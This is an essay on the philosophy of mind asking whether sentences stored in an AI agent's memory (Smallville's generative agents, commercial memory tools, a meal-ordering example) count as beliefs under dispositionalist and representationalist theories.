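# Are an AI agent's stored memories beliefs? Dispositionalist and representationalist answers

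## What is an agent's memory, and what are the two theories of belief?

A language agent is a language model placed inside an ordinary computer program that lets it observe, save notes, plan and act over many steps. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Coding assistants work this way, and so do many systems that answer customers or run errands online. Many of these agents save sentences about their current task and the people they deal with. Developers call these sentences memories.

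A person who remembers that a colleague has an allergy normally also believes it. Whether the same is true of a language agent depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role in one's thinking. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and assert as a believer would.

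An AI agent that orders meals for an office might have the sentence "Dana is allergic to peanuts" in its saved notes. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), so if the agent orders Dana a peanut dish, we can say it knew about her allergy only if it believed she had one. This matters because an agent that didn't know about the allergy needs a different fix from one that knew and ordered the dish anyway.

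### How a language agent works

A language model keeps no record of earlier calls. Each call gives it a stretch of text, the context, and the model produces a continuation. For this reason, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a part titled "LLMs are Memory-less Functions". What the model learned in training does persist in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. That learning includes general facts, such as which sauces contain peanuts, but nothing about Dana.

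Anything the agent needs to remember about Dana from Monday to Tuesday must therefore be stored outside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the surrounding code, which builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. It also manages the memory store, a set of files or a database whose text persists between calls to the model. An entry is one sentence or short note in the memory store.

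Suppose someone messages an agent to order a Thai lunch for Dana and Tom. In a step called retrieval, the program searches the memory store for relevant entries and copies some of them into the context, next to its standing instructions. The model then produces text, perhaps a request to see a restaurant's menu. The program detects the request, fetches the menu, adds it to the context and calls the model again. Eventually the model outputs an order in the required format, and the program sends it to the restaurant. Afterwards a new entry may be added to the store, such as "Dana enjoyed the green curry".

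The model reads its context, not the memory store directly. If an entry isn't in the context when the model produces an output, it has no influence on that output, however clearly it is worded. Even when the entry is in the context, the output may or may not be consistent with it.

### The Smallville agents

The standard case in the philosophical discussion is the agent design from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put twenty-five agents in a simulated town called Smallville. All of them ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Models are now far better, and Smallville is no longer a good example of what agents can do. Philosophers still use the design because *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines a "language agent" as a system built much like these, and argues that a sentence in such an agent's memory is the best candidate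 for one of its beliefs.

Each agent starts with a one-paragraph biography. John Lin's describes him as a man who runs the pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory. So the researchers wrote John's first memories, which describe things he has never observed.

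From then on, at every step of the simulation, a server sends each agent's memory sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty", which describe the people and objects within the agent's visual range. These sentences are stored in the memory stream, a list that records each item's text, when it was created and when it was last used. The stream soon outgrows the context, and summarizing all of it works badly. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a bland reply about collaborations and cleanliness. She gave a better reply when she was given a selection of relevant memories instead, mentioning making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

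A score for each entry decides the selection:

score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance

An entry's recency decays exponentially, by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved it. An entry keeps about 89 per cent of its value after a day without retrieval, and half after 138 hours, or nearly six days. Each retrieval resets the hours to zero, so entries in regular use tend to stay near the top.

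When the program adds an entry to the stream, it sets the entry's importance by prompting the model to rate its poignancy from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up or a college acceptance). The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking one's crush out on a date 8.

Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to a query describing the present situation. The program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It rescales all three measures to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, with the weights a, b and c all set to 1. Finally, it puts the highest-scoring entries into the context, as many as fit.

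Agents that stored only observations generalised poorly. When one agent, a student named Klaus Mueller, was asked which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events sum to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the agent's latest hundred entries and prompts it for the three most salient questions that those entries could answer. The program then retrieves entries using each question as a query, and the model draws general conclusions from them, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, and cites the supporting entries. The program saves these conclusions in the same stream, with pointers to the evidence, and later reflections can build on them.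 When Klaus could draw on reflections, he chose Maria, who also does research.

The program stores plans for a similar reason. A model that chooses each action separately has Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So each morning the program prompts the model for an outline of the day in five to eight parts, saves it in the stream, and has the model break it down into hours and then into blocks of five to fifteen minutes. The program can revise the plan during the day. When John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves John's memories about Eddy (that he is composing a piece for his class and likes to walk while thinking about music) and prompts the model with these and the new observation to decide whether John should react. If he should, the program has the plan rewritten from that moment on.

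In the last step, the program carries out the action that the model describes in a sentence, such as "Isabella is making espresso for a customer". It has the model pick a place from a list of areas the agent knows, moves the agent's figure there with ordinary path-finding code, and prompts the model for the new state of the object in use. The coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee", and any nearby agent can then observe the change.

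The resulting behavior could look purposeful. Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited people and decorated the café, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five agents came at the right time. In a footnote, the researchers caution that describing agents as doing things and going places is shorthand and does not imply genuine agency.

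The design has outlasted the model it used. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) classes it as one of three foundational systems and reports that most retrieval-based memories still use its scoring scheme. Researchers also still use the architecture to simulate social life. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), agents host and attend events using the same kind of memory bank, importance scores and weighted retrieval.

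### The memory of agents in 2026

Several products skip the scoring and give the model a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which a user wants help with a customer's complaint. The model outputs a request to list its memory folder, and the developer's program carries it out and returns the names of two files, one on customer-service guidelines and one on refund policies. The model then requests the guidelines. Their text, which includes a rule to address customers by their first name, is added to the context, and the model starts on its reply. The example shows no request for the refund file, so only that file's name reaches the context. To make sure that the model checks the folder, the service automatically adds an instruction to view it before doing anything else, and to assume that the context might vanish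 at any moment.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes much the same arrangement for longer-running agents. Each session starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent has built up is lost when the session ends unless it was saved to a memory store. A store holds up to 10,000 documents and appears to the agent as a directory. Developers can fill it before any agent has run, correct entries by hand and restore earlier versions. So, as with John Lin's biography, an entry need not record anything the agent found out for itself.

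Coding agents combine text that always loads with text that loads only on request. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the program Claude Code loads the user's instruction file into the context at the start of every session. It also loads the beginning of an index of notes that the model has written for itself (the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first). More detailed notes are kept in separate files that load only when the model opens them. Anthropic adds that all this text is context, not enforced rules. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one, and a developer who needs to rule out an action altogether should use a different mechanism. OpenAI's *Memories* similarly advises users of Codex, the company's coding agent, to treat memories as an aid to recall and to keep rules that must always apply in the project's own documents.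 How closely agents follow their stored text has to be measured.

Google's version is closer to Smallville. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* lets a developer retrieve either all the memories saved about a user or only those most similar to the current conversation, and insert them into the prompt. The agent can write memories itself, and the service can also extract them from conversations. According to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, the service keeps adding, updating and removing memories over time.

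The Smallville stream lacked that last feature, since entries were only ever added to it. ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in April 2024, hold details that users ask it to keep, such as dietary preferences (OpenAI, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*). Such notes go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in June 2026, describes a background process that reads past conversations and updates the memories. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the user went. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar process for memory stores that have filled with duplicates and contradictions. The process writes a new, reorganised store and leaves the old one unchanged.

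### What philosophers mean by belief

Philosophers use "believe" more broadly than people do in everyday English, where "I believe so" often signals doubt. They use it for the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. Most of what a person believes in this sense is ordinary, such as that she has a head or that there is a mug on the desk.

Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition. Tom may fear that Dana is allergic to peanuts, her doctor may doubt it and Dana may believe it, and all three attitudes concern one proposition. The entry in the meal agent's store is a sentence, and no one disputes which proposition it expresses. The open question is whether the agent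 believes that proposition.

Beliefs also outlast the moments when we think of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry considers plaid ties hideous. He seldom thinks about this, but he holds the opinion all week, even while asleep. Philosophers call the passing thought an occurrent belief and the lasting state a dispositional or standing belief. "Stored belief" is a safer term for the lasting state, because people who reject dispositionalism also use "dispositional belief". A common picture of human memory treats a stored belief as a representation in a warehouse. The belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves the representation for use. An agent's memory store resembles the warehouse, and its context resembles the place where retrieved representations are used. Strict dispositionalists need not accept this picture. For them, Harry's passing thought may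 be only a sign of his belief, as a particular outburst is a sign of an excitable temper.

### The two theories

According to representationalism, to believe P is to have an internal representation with the content P that plays the right causal role. On most versions, the representation must be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants, not just exist somewhere in the system. Philosophers sometimes say that such a representation is in the "belief box", which is a metaphor for its role, not a place in the head. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while others compare them to maps. A cruder version of the theory drops the condition about causal role and counts anything in storage as a belief.

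According to dispositionalism, to believe P is to be disposed to act, infer and, on some versions, feel as someone who believes P would. A disposition concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, even if they never arise. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. Someone who believes that Dana is allergic to peanuts would say so if asked, leave the peanut sauce off her order, conclude that she should not eat peanut brittle, and show surprise on seeing her eat some without harm. Older versions of the theory kept to outward behaviour. Later, more liberal ones add private responses, such as feeling surprised or silently drawing a conclusion. The whole open-ended set of dispositions is the belief's dispositional profile. Internal representations may well produce this profile, but on this theory they matter to belief only because they produce it.

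### Three versions of the allergy case

The two theories agree when the agent's memory works properly. The entry "Dana is allergic to peanuts" reaches the context whenever it is relevant to an order, and the agent acts on it and says so when asked. A representationalist and a dispositionalist can both call this belief, setting aside any demand for conscious feeling. Small changes to the case make them disagree.

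Suppose the entry is never retrieved, which could easily happen under Smallville's scoring. The importance scale measures poignancy, and a food allergy is not very poignant. Say the entry gets 0.4 for importance, 0.1 for recency because it hasn't been retrieved in weeks, and 0.6 for relevance to a Thai lunch, for a total of 1.1. "Dana enjoyed the green curry", saved yesterday, might get 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.8. If the context has room for only one of them, only the curry entry is retrieved. Park and colleagues list failures to retrieve the relevant memory among their agents' most common errors. In a file-based system, the same note could be on line 240 of an index of which only the first 200 lines load. In either case, the sentence in storage is true and clearly worded but never affects what the agent orders.

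Or suppose the agent retrieves the entry but doesn't act on it. Dana asks whether the agent has her allergy on file, and it replies that she is allergic to peanuts and that it will take care. A minute later it orders her a pad thai with crushed peanuts. The entry was in its context both times. The agent has the part of the dispositional profile that concerns what it says, but it lacks the disposition to avoid ordering her food with peanuts.

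In the last version, the agent avoids satay whenever it orders for Dana, although no entry mentions satay. The store contains only the sentence about peanuts, and the link between peanuts and satay sauce comes from the model's training. The agent behaves just as if it believed that Dana should not have satay, but that belief is not in its files. People have countless beliefs like this. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and has presumably not stored each of these separately. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit.

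## Why might a sentence in memory count as a belief?

The entry "Dana is allergic to peanuts" looks a lot like a belief. It is about Dana, it is true or false, and the agent's program is designed partly so that such sentences affect what the agent orders. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents satisfy almost all the leading theories of belief. They don't defend any one theory, but take them in order of how much each requires of a believer's internal workings, from dispositionalism to representationalism.

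In the dispositionalist part of the paper, they argue that the best candidate for believing P is having a declarative sentence with P as its content in the memory stream. They immediately add that this state comes with the right dispositions to speak and act and, given how the system works, the right dispositions to reason. Earlier in the paper, they explain that the stored text gets its role from the program, which determines how the model processes the text when the agent acts. So they never claim that storage is enough. If a developer copied John Lin's memories to a backup disk that no program reads, the disk would hold the same sentences, but their argument wouldn't imply that it had beliefs.

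They treat desires in the same way, with a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P" as the candidate for the desire that P. Isabella's goal of holding a party went into her planning module. They argue that without this goal, little would connect the many conversations in which she invited people and asked what they would like to do at the party.

### Fodor's three conditions

For representationalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on a test that Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987. According to Fodor, a psychological theory is a theory of beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. First, the states must be true or false, for beliefs, or satisfied or unsatisfied, for desires, depending on how the world is. Second, they must have causal powers. Third, they must largely fit the generalisations about beliefs and desires that people use, mostly without stating them,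 to explain one another's behaviour.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives one of Fodor's sample generalisations: if someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes they can bring about Q, then, all else being equal, they will try to bring about Q. In Fodor's example, John wants it to rain, believes it won't unless he washes his car, and believes he can wash it, so he tries to wash it. "All else being equal" allows for exceptions, such as a downpour before he starts. The meal agent fits this pattern when it has instructions to get everyone a lunch they can safely eat, retrieves the entry about Dana's allergy and orders her a dish without peanuts.

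Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that language agents meet all three conditions. English sentences are true or false, having a sentence in memory directly affects an agent's behaviour, and an observer can work out what the agent will do from the beliefs and desires in its files. They conclude that language agents even fit Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language.

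The condition about truth seems to be met if the sentences have their ordinary meanings, though some philosophers dispute that they do. The causal condition is easy to test in a particular case, for example by changing "peanuts" to "shellfish" in Dana's entry, repeating the lunch order and seeing whether the agent now picks the pad thai. The condition about commonsense generalisations is harder to test because it concerns how agents usually behave, which no description of the architecture can establish. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example of such behaviour is the Valentine's Day party. If agents often ignored the entries they retrieved, the generalisations would be false of those entries.

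There is also a gap between what the test could establish and the claim about sentences in memory. An agent could have states that meet Fodor's conditions while many of the sentences in its memory are neither beliefs nor desires. Fodor's own statement of representationalism shows what is missing. In simplified form:

O has attitude A towards P if and only if O bears relation R to a mental representation M, and M means that P.

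On the representationalist view, an organism has an attitude, such as belief or fear, when it stands in a certain functional or computational relation to a mental representation. Each attitude has its own relation. If Tom fears that Dana is allergic and Dana believes it, both have a representation with the same meaning, but they stand in different relations to it. An entry in an agent's memory store could at most be the representation. To believe what the entry expresses, the agent must also stand in the belief relation to it.

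### The belief box

"Belief box" is the usual shorthand for that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks which elements make up water, the robot accesses the sentence, combines it with others and answers correctly. The robot can act like a person with this belief because it is disposed to access the sentence on the right occasions. The encyclopedia uses the robot as an analogy for the human mind, but if the stored sentence were in English, the robot would closely resemble an AI agent with a memory store.

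The word "box" is misleading here because a memory store is a kind of box. Pautz, in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, points out that the belief relation doesn't require a single container. A developer would not build a belief box just by creating a folder called "beliefs", and an agent with its notes scattered over forty files might still have one. The metaphor helps to explain why people can hope, fear or doubt the same things that they can believe, since the same type of sentence can go into different boxes.

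Pautz notes that Fodor mostly left open what puts a sentence in the belief box. He develops a tentative suggestion by Fodor and Ernest Lepore into one sufficient condition. Suppose one group of inner sentences typically interacts with a second group to cause actions, and these actions would satisfy the second group if the first were true. Then the first group is in the belief box and the second is in the desire box. In his example, a chimp pushes a stick into a hole in a tree to get termites. The chimp's sentence about what the stick will do is in the belief box, and its sentence about getting termites is in the desire box. Dana's entry is also in the belief box if the agent typically combines it with the instruction to order safe lunches and orders accordingly.

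Pautz argues that this condition gives wrong results. He imagines one of our ancestors, from before humans had language, in an experiment. She gets cheese if she presses a button when two colour chips look different, and a shock if she presses it when they look the same. She sees a red chip and a green chip, and she presses. Her inner sentences are "the colours are different" and "if I press when they are different, I get cheese". On the last trial, a malfunction replaces these with "the colours are the same" and "if I press when they are the same, I get cheese". The two errors cancel out, so her experiences and dispositions don't change and she presses as before. But the new sentences also meet the condition for being in the belief box, so she now counts as believing that red and green look the same. Pautz calls this secret scrambling and thinks the verdict is false. Stricter conditions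 on the box would avoid that verdict, but he argues that they would imply that she secretly loses her beliefs instead.

Such a change would be hard to hide in an ordinary memory store, because the agent talks. Suppose one entry puts Dana in group A, another reserves peanut-free meals for group A, and a fault changes "A" to "B" in both. The agent still orders the same meals, but it now gives a different answer when someone asks which group Dana is in. In Pautz's example, no such difference can arise, because the ancestor has no language.

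### Four theses about stored beliefs

Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, gives the clearest list of what a strong representationalist has to accept, though he opposes the view. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) complains that representationalists mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) divides what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum, into four theses: Presence, Discreteness, Kinematics and Specificity. He thinks these theses fit human minds badly. It is easier to check whether they fit a memory store, since anyone with access can open the files.

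According to Presence, a person who believes P has, in the standard case, which excludes tacit beliefs, a representation with the content P somewhere in the mind. Nobody can check this by looking inside a person's head, but a text search of the meal agent's files will find "Dana is allergic to peanuts." Presence makes a representation necessary for belief but not sufficient, so finding the sentence doesn't settle whether the agent has the belief, though finding nothing would be a reason to doubt that it does.

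Discreteness is the thesis that a representation is normally either present or absent, never partly present. Schwitzgebel allows only brief or rare exceptions. Memory stores fit this thesis about as well as anything could, because an entry either exists or doesn't, and deleting it takes an instant. How easily the program finds an entry does come in degrees. In Smallville, an entry's recency score fell between retrievals, but the entry remained in the memory stream word for word. A person who slowly forgets a colleague's name over many years seems different, since there may be no moment at which she stops believing that it is his name, whereas a program can record the moment an entry is deleted.

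According to Kinematics, rational actions come from beliefs and desires that interact causally in virtue of what they are about, or at least in virtue of features of the system that match what they are about. Rational inferences come from beliefs that interact with each other in the same way. The store does worse on this condition. "Dana is allergic to peanuts" can sit next to "The pad thai at Lotus contains peanuts" for a year without any effect. The two sentences interact only when the program puts both in the context and the model produces an output from them. If a language agent satisfies Kinematics, it does so mostly because of how the model processes the sentences.

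Specificity is the further claim that an action or inference comes from one particular set of beliefs and desires and not from other, closely related ones. A developer can log every entry the program retrieves and check that, when the agent ordered Dana's lunch, the peanut entry was in the context and the green curry entry was not. Psychologists have no such log for people. But the log does not show which of the retrieved sentences affected the order, and Schwitzgebel regards the corresponding question about people as a serious problem for representationalists.

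So a memory store has the separate, countable items that Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists wrongly expect to find in people. We don't have to speculate about whether an agent has them. But a file of song lyrics would also satisfy Presence and Discreteness, and an agent could retrieve particular lines from it. The theses describe what stored beliefs would be like, but they don't determine which stored sentences are beliefs.

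### How beliefs are supposed to behave

Identifying which stored sentences are beliefs requires knowing the causal role that beliefs play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal connections that philosophers often treat as typical of belief. Two concern what causes beliefs. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red, and thinking about two things one believes, Q and "if Q then P", typically causes the belief that P. The other two concern what beliefs cause. Someone who wants a result and believes that a certain action would lead to it typically forms the intention to act, and someone who believes P typically asserts it when conditions favour sincerity. The encyclopedia suggests that dispositionalists can be thought of as treating only the effects as essential. Representationalists can also take a belief's causes into account.

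Many of the Smallville agents' entries have the right sort of origin. "The refrigerator is empty" enters an agent's stream because the agent's figure is near an empty refrigerator, and reflections come from earlier entries by something like inference. John's first memories lack this sort of origin because the researchers typed them in. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and a person with one implanted memory might well believe it. It is less clear whether an agent believes its memories when its developer has filled the whole store in advance.

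Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn, whom the encyclopedia also names as prominent advocates of representationalism, hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation. They think regularities in how people acquire, store and change their beliefs make this relation belief rather than hope or desire, and that cognitive science has to discover those regularities. This makes them psychofunctionalists. David Lewis, by contrast, took the role of belief from commonsense platitudes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents satisfy Lewis's version more or less by design, but they concede that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to attribute beliefs to the agents because their inner workings differ so much from people's.

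How much an agent's memory differs from human belief depends on which regularity we compare. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, even when they don't consciously endorse what they hear or read. The Smallville program similarly adds every observation to the agent's memory stream, and the agent can't decline any. In the newer file-based systems, the model usually has to output a request to save a note, which is more like deciding to write something down.

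Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also deny that people keep all their beliefs in one consistent store. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the nearby railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On their account, he could go on believing all three because he stored them in separate fragments and didn't use them together. An AI agent's memory store is fragmented in much the same way. If someone changes the entry for Dana's desk from the third floor to the fifth, the entry "Leave Dana's lunch on the third floor" stays as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that language-like representations generally have this weakness. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else on the map at once, but after correcting one sentence, you have to correct the others separately.

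The form of a representation matters too. In a classic experiment, people who had to pick the spades and clubs out of a deck were much faster and made fewer errors than people who had to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, even though these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the best explanation is that the two groups represent the task differently, since the second group's representation contains negations that take time to process. The form of a memory entry can also affect whether it is retrieved. "Dana is allergic to groundnuts" is true in the same circumstances as the entry about peanuts, but its embedding is different, so under Smallville's scoring the program might retrieve one and not the other.

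Stored entries only partly resemble beliefs in how they support inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suspect that there is no better candidate for an essential feature of belief than its readiness to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. They cite a study in which people saw a sentence like "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then a 3, shown too briefly for them to notice. The unnoticed 3 made them respond faster to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their response to a 3, so the inference seems to happen automatically. An agent's entries can combine with almost anything once they are in the context together, but no inference takes place while they are in storage. Smallville's agents did connect stored entries through reflection without any outside request, but only when the program's importance total passed its threshold.

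Smallville's memory entries fit the regularities about strength less well. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, beliefs become more accessible the more often a person activates them, and they grow stronger over time even if left alone. Smallville's recency score reproduces the effect of use, because each retrieval resets it. But entries left alone become harder to retrieve, and they have no degree of conviction. The importance score does not measure conviction, since a rumour could get a high score.

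Entries differ most from human beliefs in how they change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a central place to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they meet evidence against something they believe. In a 1959 experiment, participants spent a long time on the dull task of turning knobs, then were paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while those paid $1 had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. People often do this without noticing, and they tend to change whichever belief is easiest to change.

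Nothing like this happens in a memory store. If a program saves "Dana has no allergies" next to the peanut entry, both stay there. A maintenance process like Anthropic's Dreams might later find the contradiction and write a cleaner store, but that is more like editing than protecting one's self-image. Perhaps a language model shows something like dissonance when it has both sentences in its context, but that would be a fact about the model's outputs, not the files.

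On a strict reading of psychofunctionalism, entries are not beliefs. The standard objection is that the theory is chauvinistic, because it makes the peculiarities of human psychology a condition for having beliefs at all. An alien who dropped every opinion as soon as the evidence turned against it would then count as having no beliefs. The objection seems right about dissonance, which looks more like a human failing than part of what belief is. It is less convincing about inference, because if a creature's stored sentences never combined to produce any conclusion, we would have reason to doubt that it believed them, whether it was human or alien.

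### Entries that are not beliefs

Some entries don't play the role of belief on any theory. Besides Dana's allergy, the meal agent might have saved a goal ("Keep lunches under $15 each"), a plan ("Order by 11:30 on Tuesdays"), a report of someone else's opinion ("Tom thinks Lotus has gone downhill"), a guess ("Dana may be avoiding sesame too") and an advertisement (a line copied from a restaurant's website about the best pad thai in the city). The program may keep all of these in the same file and format as the peanut entry, much as Smallville's stream mixed plans with observations.

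Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. If Dana turns out not to be allergic, the peanut entry is wrong and someone should correct it. If lunch comes to $20 a head, the agent has overspent, but the budget entry isn't wrong. An entry's location and grammar don't settle its direction of fit. "Lunch is at noon" could be something the agent observed, a plan or a rule, and one would have to see what the agent does when lunch is late. If it revises the entry, the sentence works like a belief, and if it complains to the restaurant, the sentence works more like a plan.

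Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's formula has trouble distinguishing a desire from a belief about that desire. Suppose that Isabella's memory contains "You desire that there be a party". This declarative sentence is a belief that she desires a party under the formula for belief, and the desire itself under the formula for desire. But people can believe they have a desire that they lack. A student may sincerely believe that she wants to be a doctor and find out, after years of avoiding every step towards it, that she never did. To tell whether Isabella has the desire or only the belief, we have to check whether the sentence leads her to send invitations and put up decorations, or only to give the right answers when someone asks what she wants.

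The simple rule works for guesses and quotations if they are read literally and keep their hedges and sources. The agent would then believe that Tom thinks Lotus has gone downhill, and that Dana may be avoiding sesame, without believing that the restaurant is worse or that sesame is off the menu. Summarizing can remove those hedges and sources. If a background process shortens "A reviewer wrote that the satay at Lotus has no peanuts" to "The satay at Lotus has no peanuts", a stranger's claim looks just like something the agent found out for itself.

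People, like memory stores, can retain a claim after losing track of its source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite the sleeper effect, in which a reader rejects a rumour because it comes from an unreliable newspaper, but over time stops connecting the claim with its source and becomes more inclined to accept it. They count the result as a belief. By the same reasoning, the reviewer's claim might become one of the agent's beliefs if the agent ordered the satay for Dana because of it. The sentence's influence on the order, rather than its place in the file, would make it a belief.

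### Does the entry mean anything to the agent?

The argument so far depends on the entry meaning that Dana is allergic to peanuts. A sceptic could say that it means this only to us. A cookbook may contain true sentences about peanuts, but it has no beliefs. Its sentences are meaningful because people write and read English, and the same may be true of the agent's files.

This objection draws support from a common view of how thought relates to language. *Three Views of Language* describes one version, on which what a person believes depends on the contents of representations in a private language, such as a language of thought, and one can explain those contents without any facts about what words in public languages mean. The agent's files seem to reverse this order, since an entry gets its content from English. If English words get their meanings from what human speakers believe and intend,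 the entry's content can't help to explain what it is to have a belief. This wouldn't trouble all representationalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of them tie the structure of thought closely to the thinker's own natural language, and they would find nothing strange in a belief held in English words.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes the more radical objection that words have meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. John Lin's biography would then be meaningful, because the researchers who wrote it intended to describe him, but his later reflections would be meaningless, because the model wrote them. This is awkward, since the program keeps both in one list and uses them in the same way. A defender of the objection could accept this and say that the reflections aren't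 John's beliefs. They might still be useful to someone who reads them, because the paper allows that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs.

Semantic externalists, who hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, can answer that deference to other speakers takes the place of intentions. Someone who has never met Dana can refer to her because he picked up her name from people who know her, and the agent picked up the name from a colleague's message. Internalists about meaning can answer that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, such as those between "peanut" and satay, shells and allergies. The paper rejects both answers. The internalist answer is also awkward for anyone who wants the entry itself to carry the content, since the connections are in the model and not in the file. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026),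 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a model's internal activations do represent the world.

Pautz mentions a further difficulty for theories that tie a word's meaning to its whole role. If any change in use may change what a word means, it is unclear how anyone can use a word wrongly. When the agent orders Dana a dish with peanuts, we want to say it made a mistake about peanuts, not that "peanuts" has stopped meaning peanuts in its files. Fodor therefore held that inner sentences keep their meanings through temporary lapses.

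Fred Dretske offers another answer, which doesn't depend on speakers. On his account, a system represents something if it has the function of tracking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field without anyone having to read them, and this guides northern bacteria down into water with little oxygen, where they thrive. A store meant to track people's diets, which a program updates when Dana reports a change, has roughly this sort of function. But its designers gave it that function, so a sceptic can say that its meaning still comes from them. Dretske also thought the bacteria don't have full beliefs, because belief requires many such systems working together, which the organism has acquired partly through learning.

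How a human would read a memory entry doesn't settle what it means. Suppose that the program negates every sentence before saving it and removes the negation when it retrieves the sentence. The file now contains "Dana is not allergic to peanuts", which would mislead anyone who opened it. The agent would still avoid peanuts when ordering for Dana and, if asked, would still say that she is allergic to them. To work out from the file what the agent believes, one would have to know about the negation. This fits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that the program gives stored text its role. A theorist who insisted that the saved sentence is a belief with its ordinary English meaning would have to say that the agent secretly believes the opposite of everything it says and acts on, which would be a software version of Pautz's scrambling case.

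Representationalists can avoid this result by saying that an entry's content depends partly on how the agent uses it. But then what the agent believes, and whether it believes anything, depends on what it would do, infer and say with the entry in place, not on the sentence alone. Dispositionalists hold that belief consists entirely of such facts.

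## What would the whole agent have to be disposed to do?

Suppose the meal agent orders Dana a pad thai and asks the restaurant to leave out the peanuts. The obvious explanation is that it believes she is allergic and wants her lunch to be safe, but it could also believe she loves peanuts and want to disappoint her. Both pairs of states would produce the same order, so anyone who defines belief by what an agent would do must also refer to desire.

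Robert Stalnaker did this in 1984 by defining each state in terms of the other. Slightly simplified from the version that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, his definitions are:

An agent desires P if it is disposed to do things that would help to bring P about if its beliefs were true.

An agent believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would help satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

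Leaving out the peanuts helps to satisfy a desire for Dana's safety if she is allergic, or a desire to disappoint her if she loves peanuts. One order doesn't show which belief and desire the agent has, but other orders can. Suppose the menu has a peanut-free soup that Dana hates. An agent that wanted to disappoint her would order it, while an agent that only wanted her to be safe would have no special reason to. On Stalnaker's definitions, the right beliefs and desires are those that together fit everything the agent is disposed to do.

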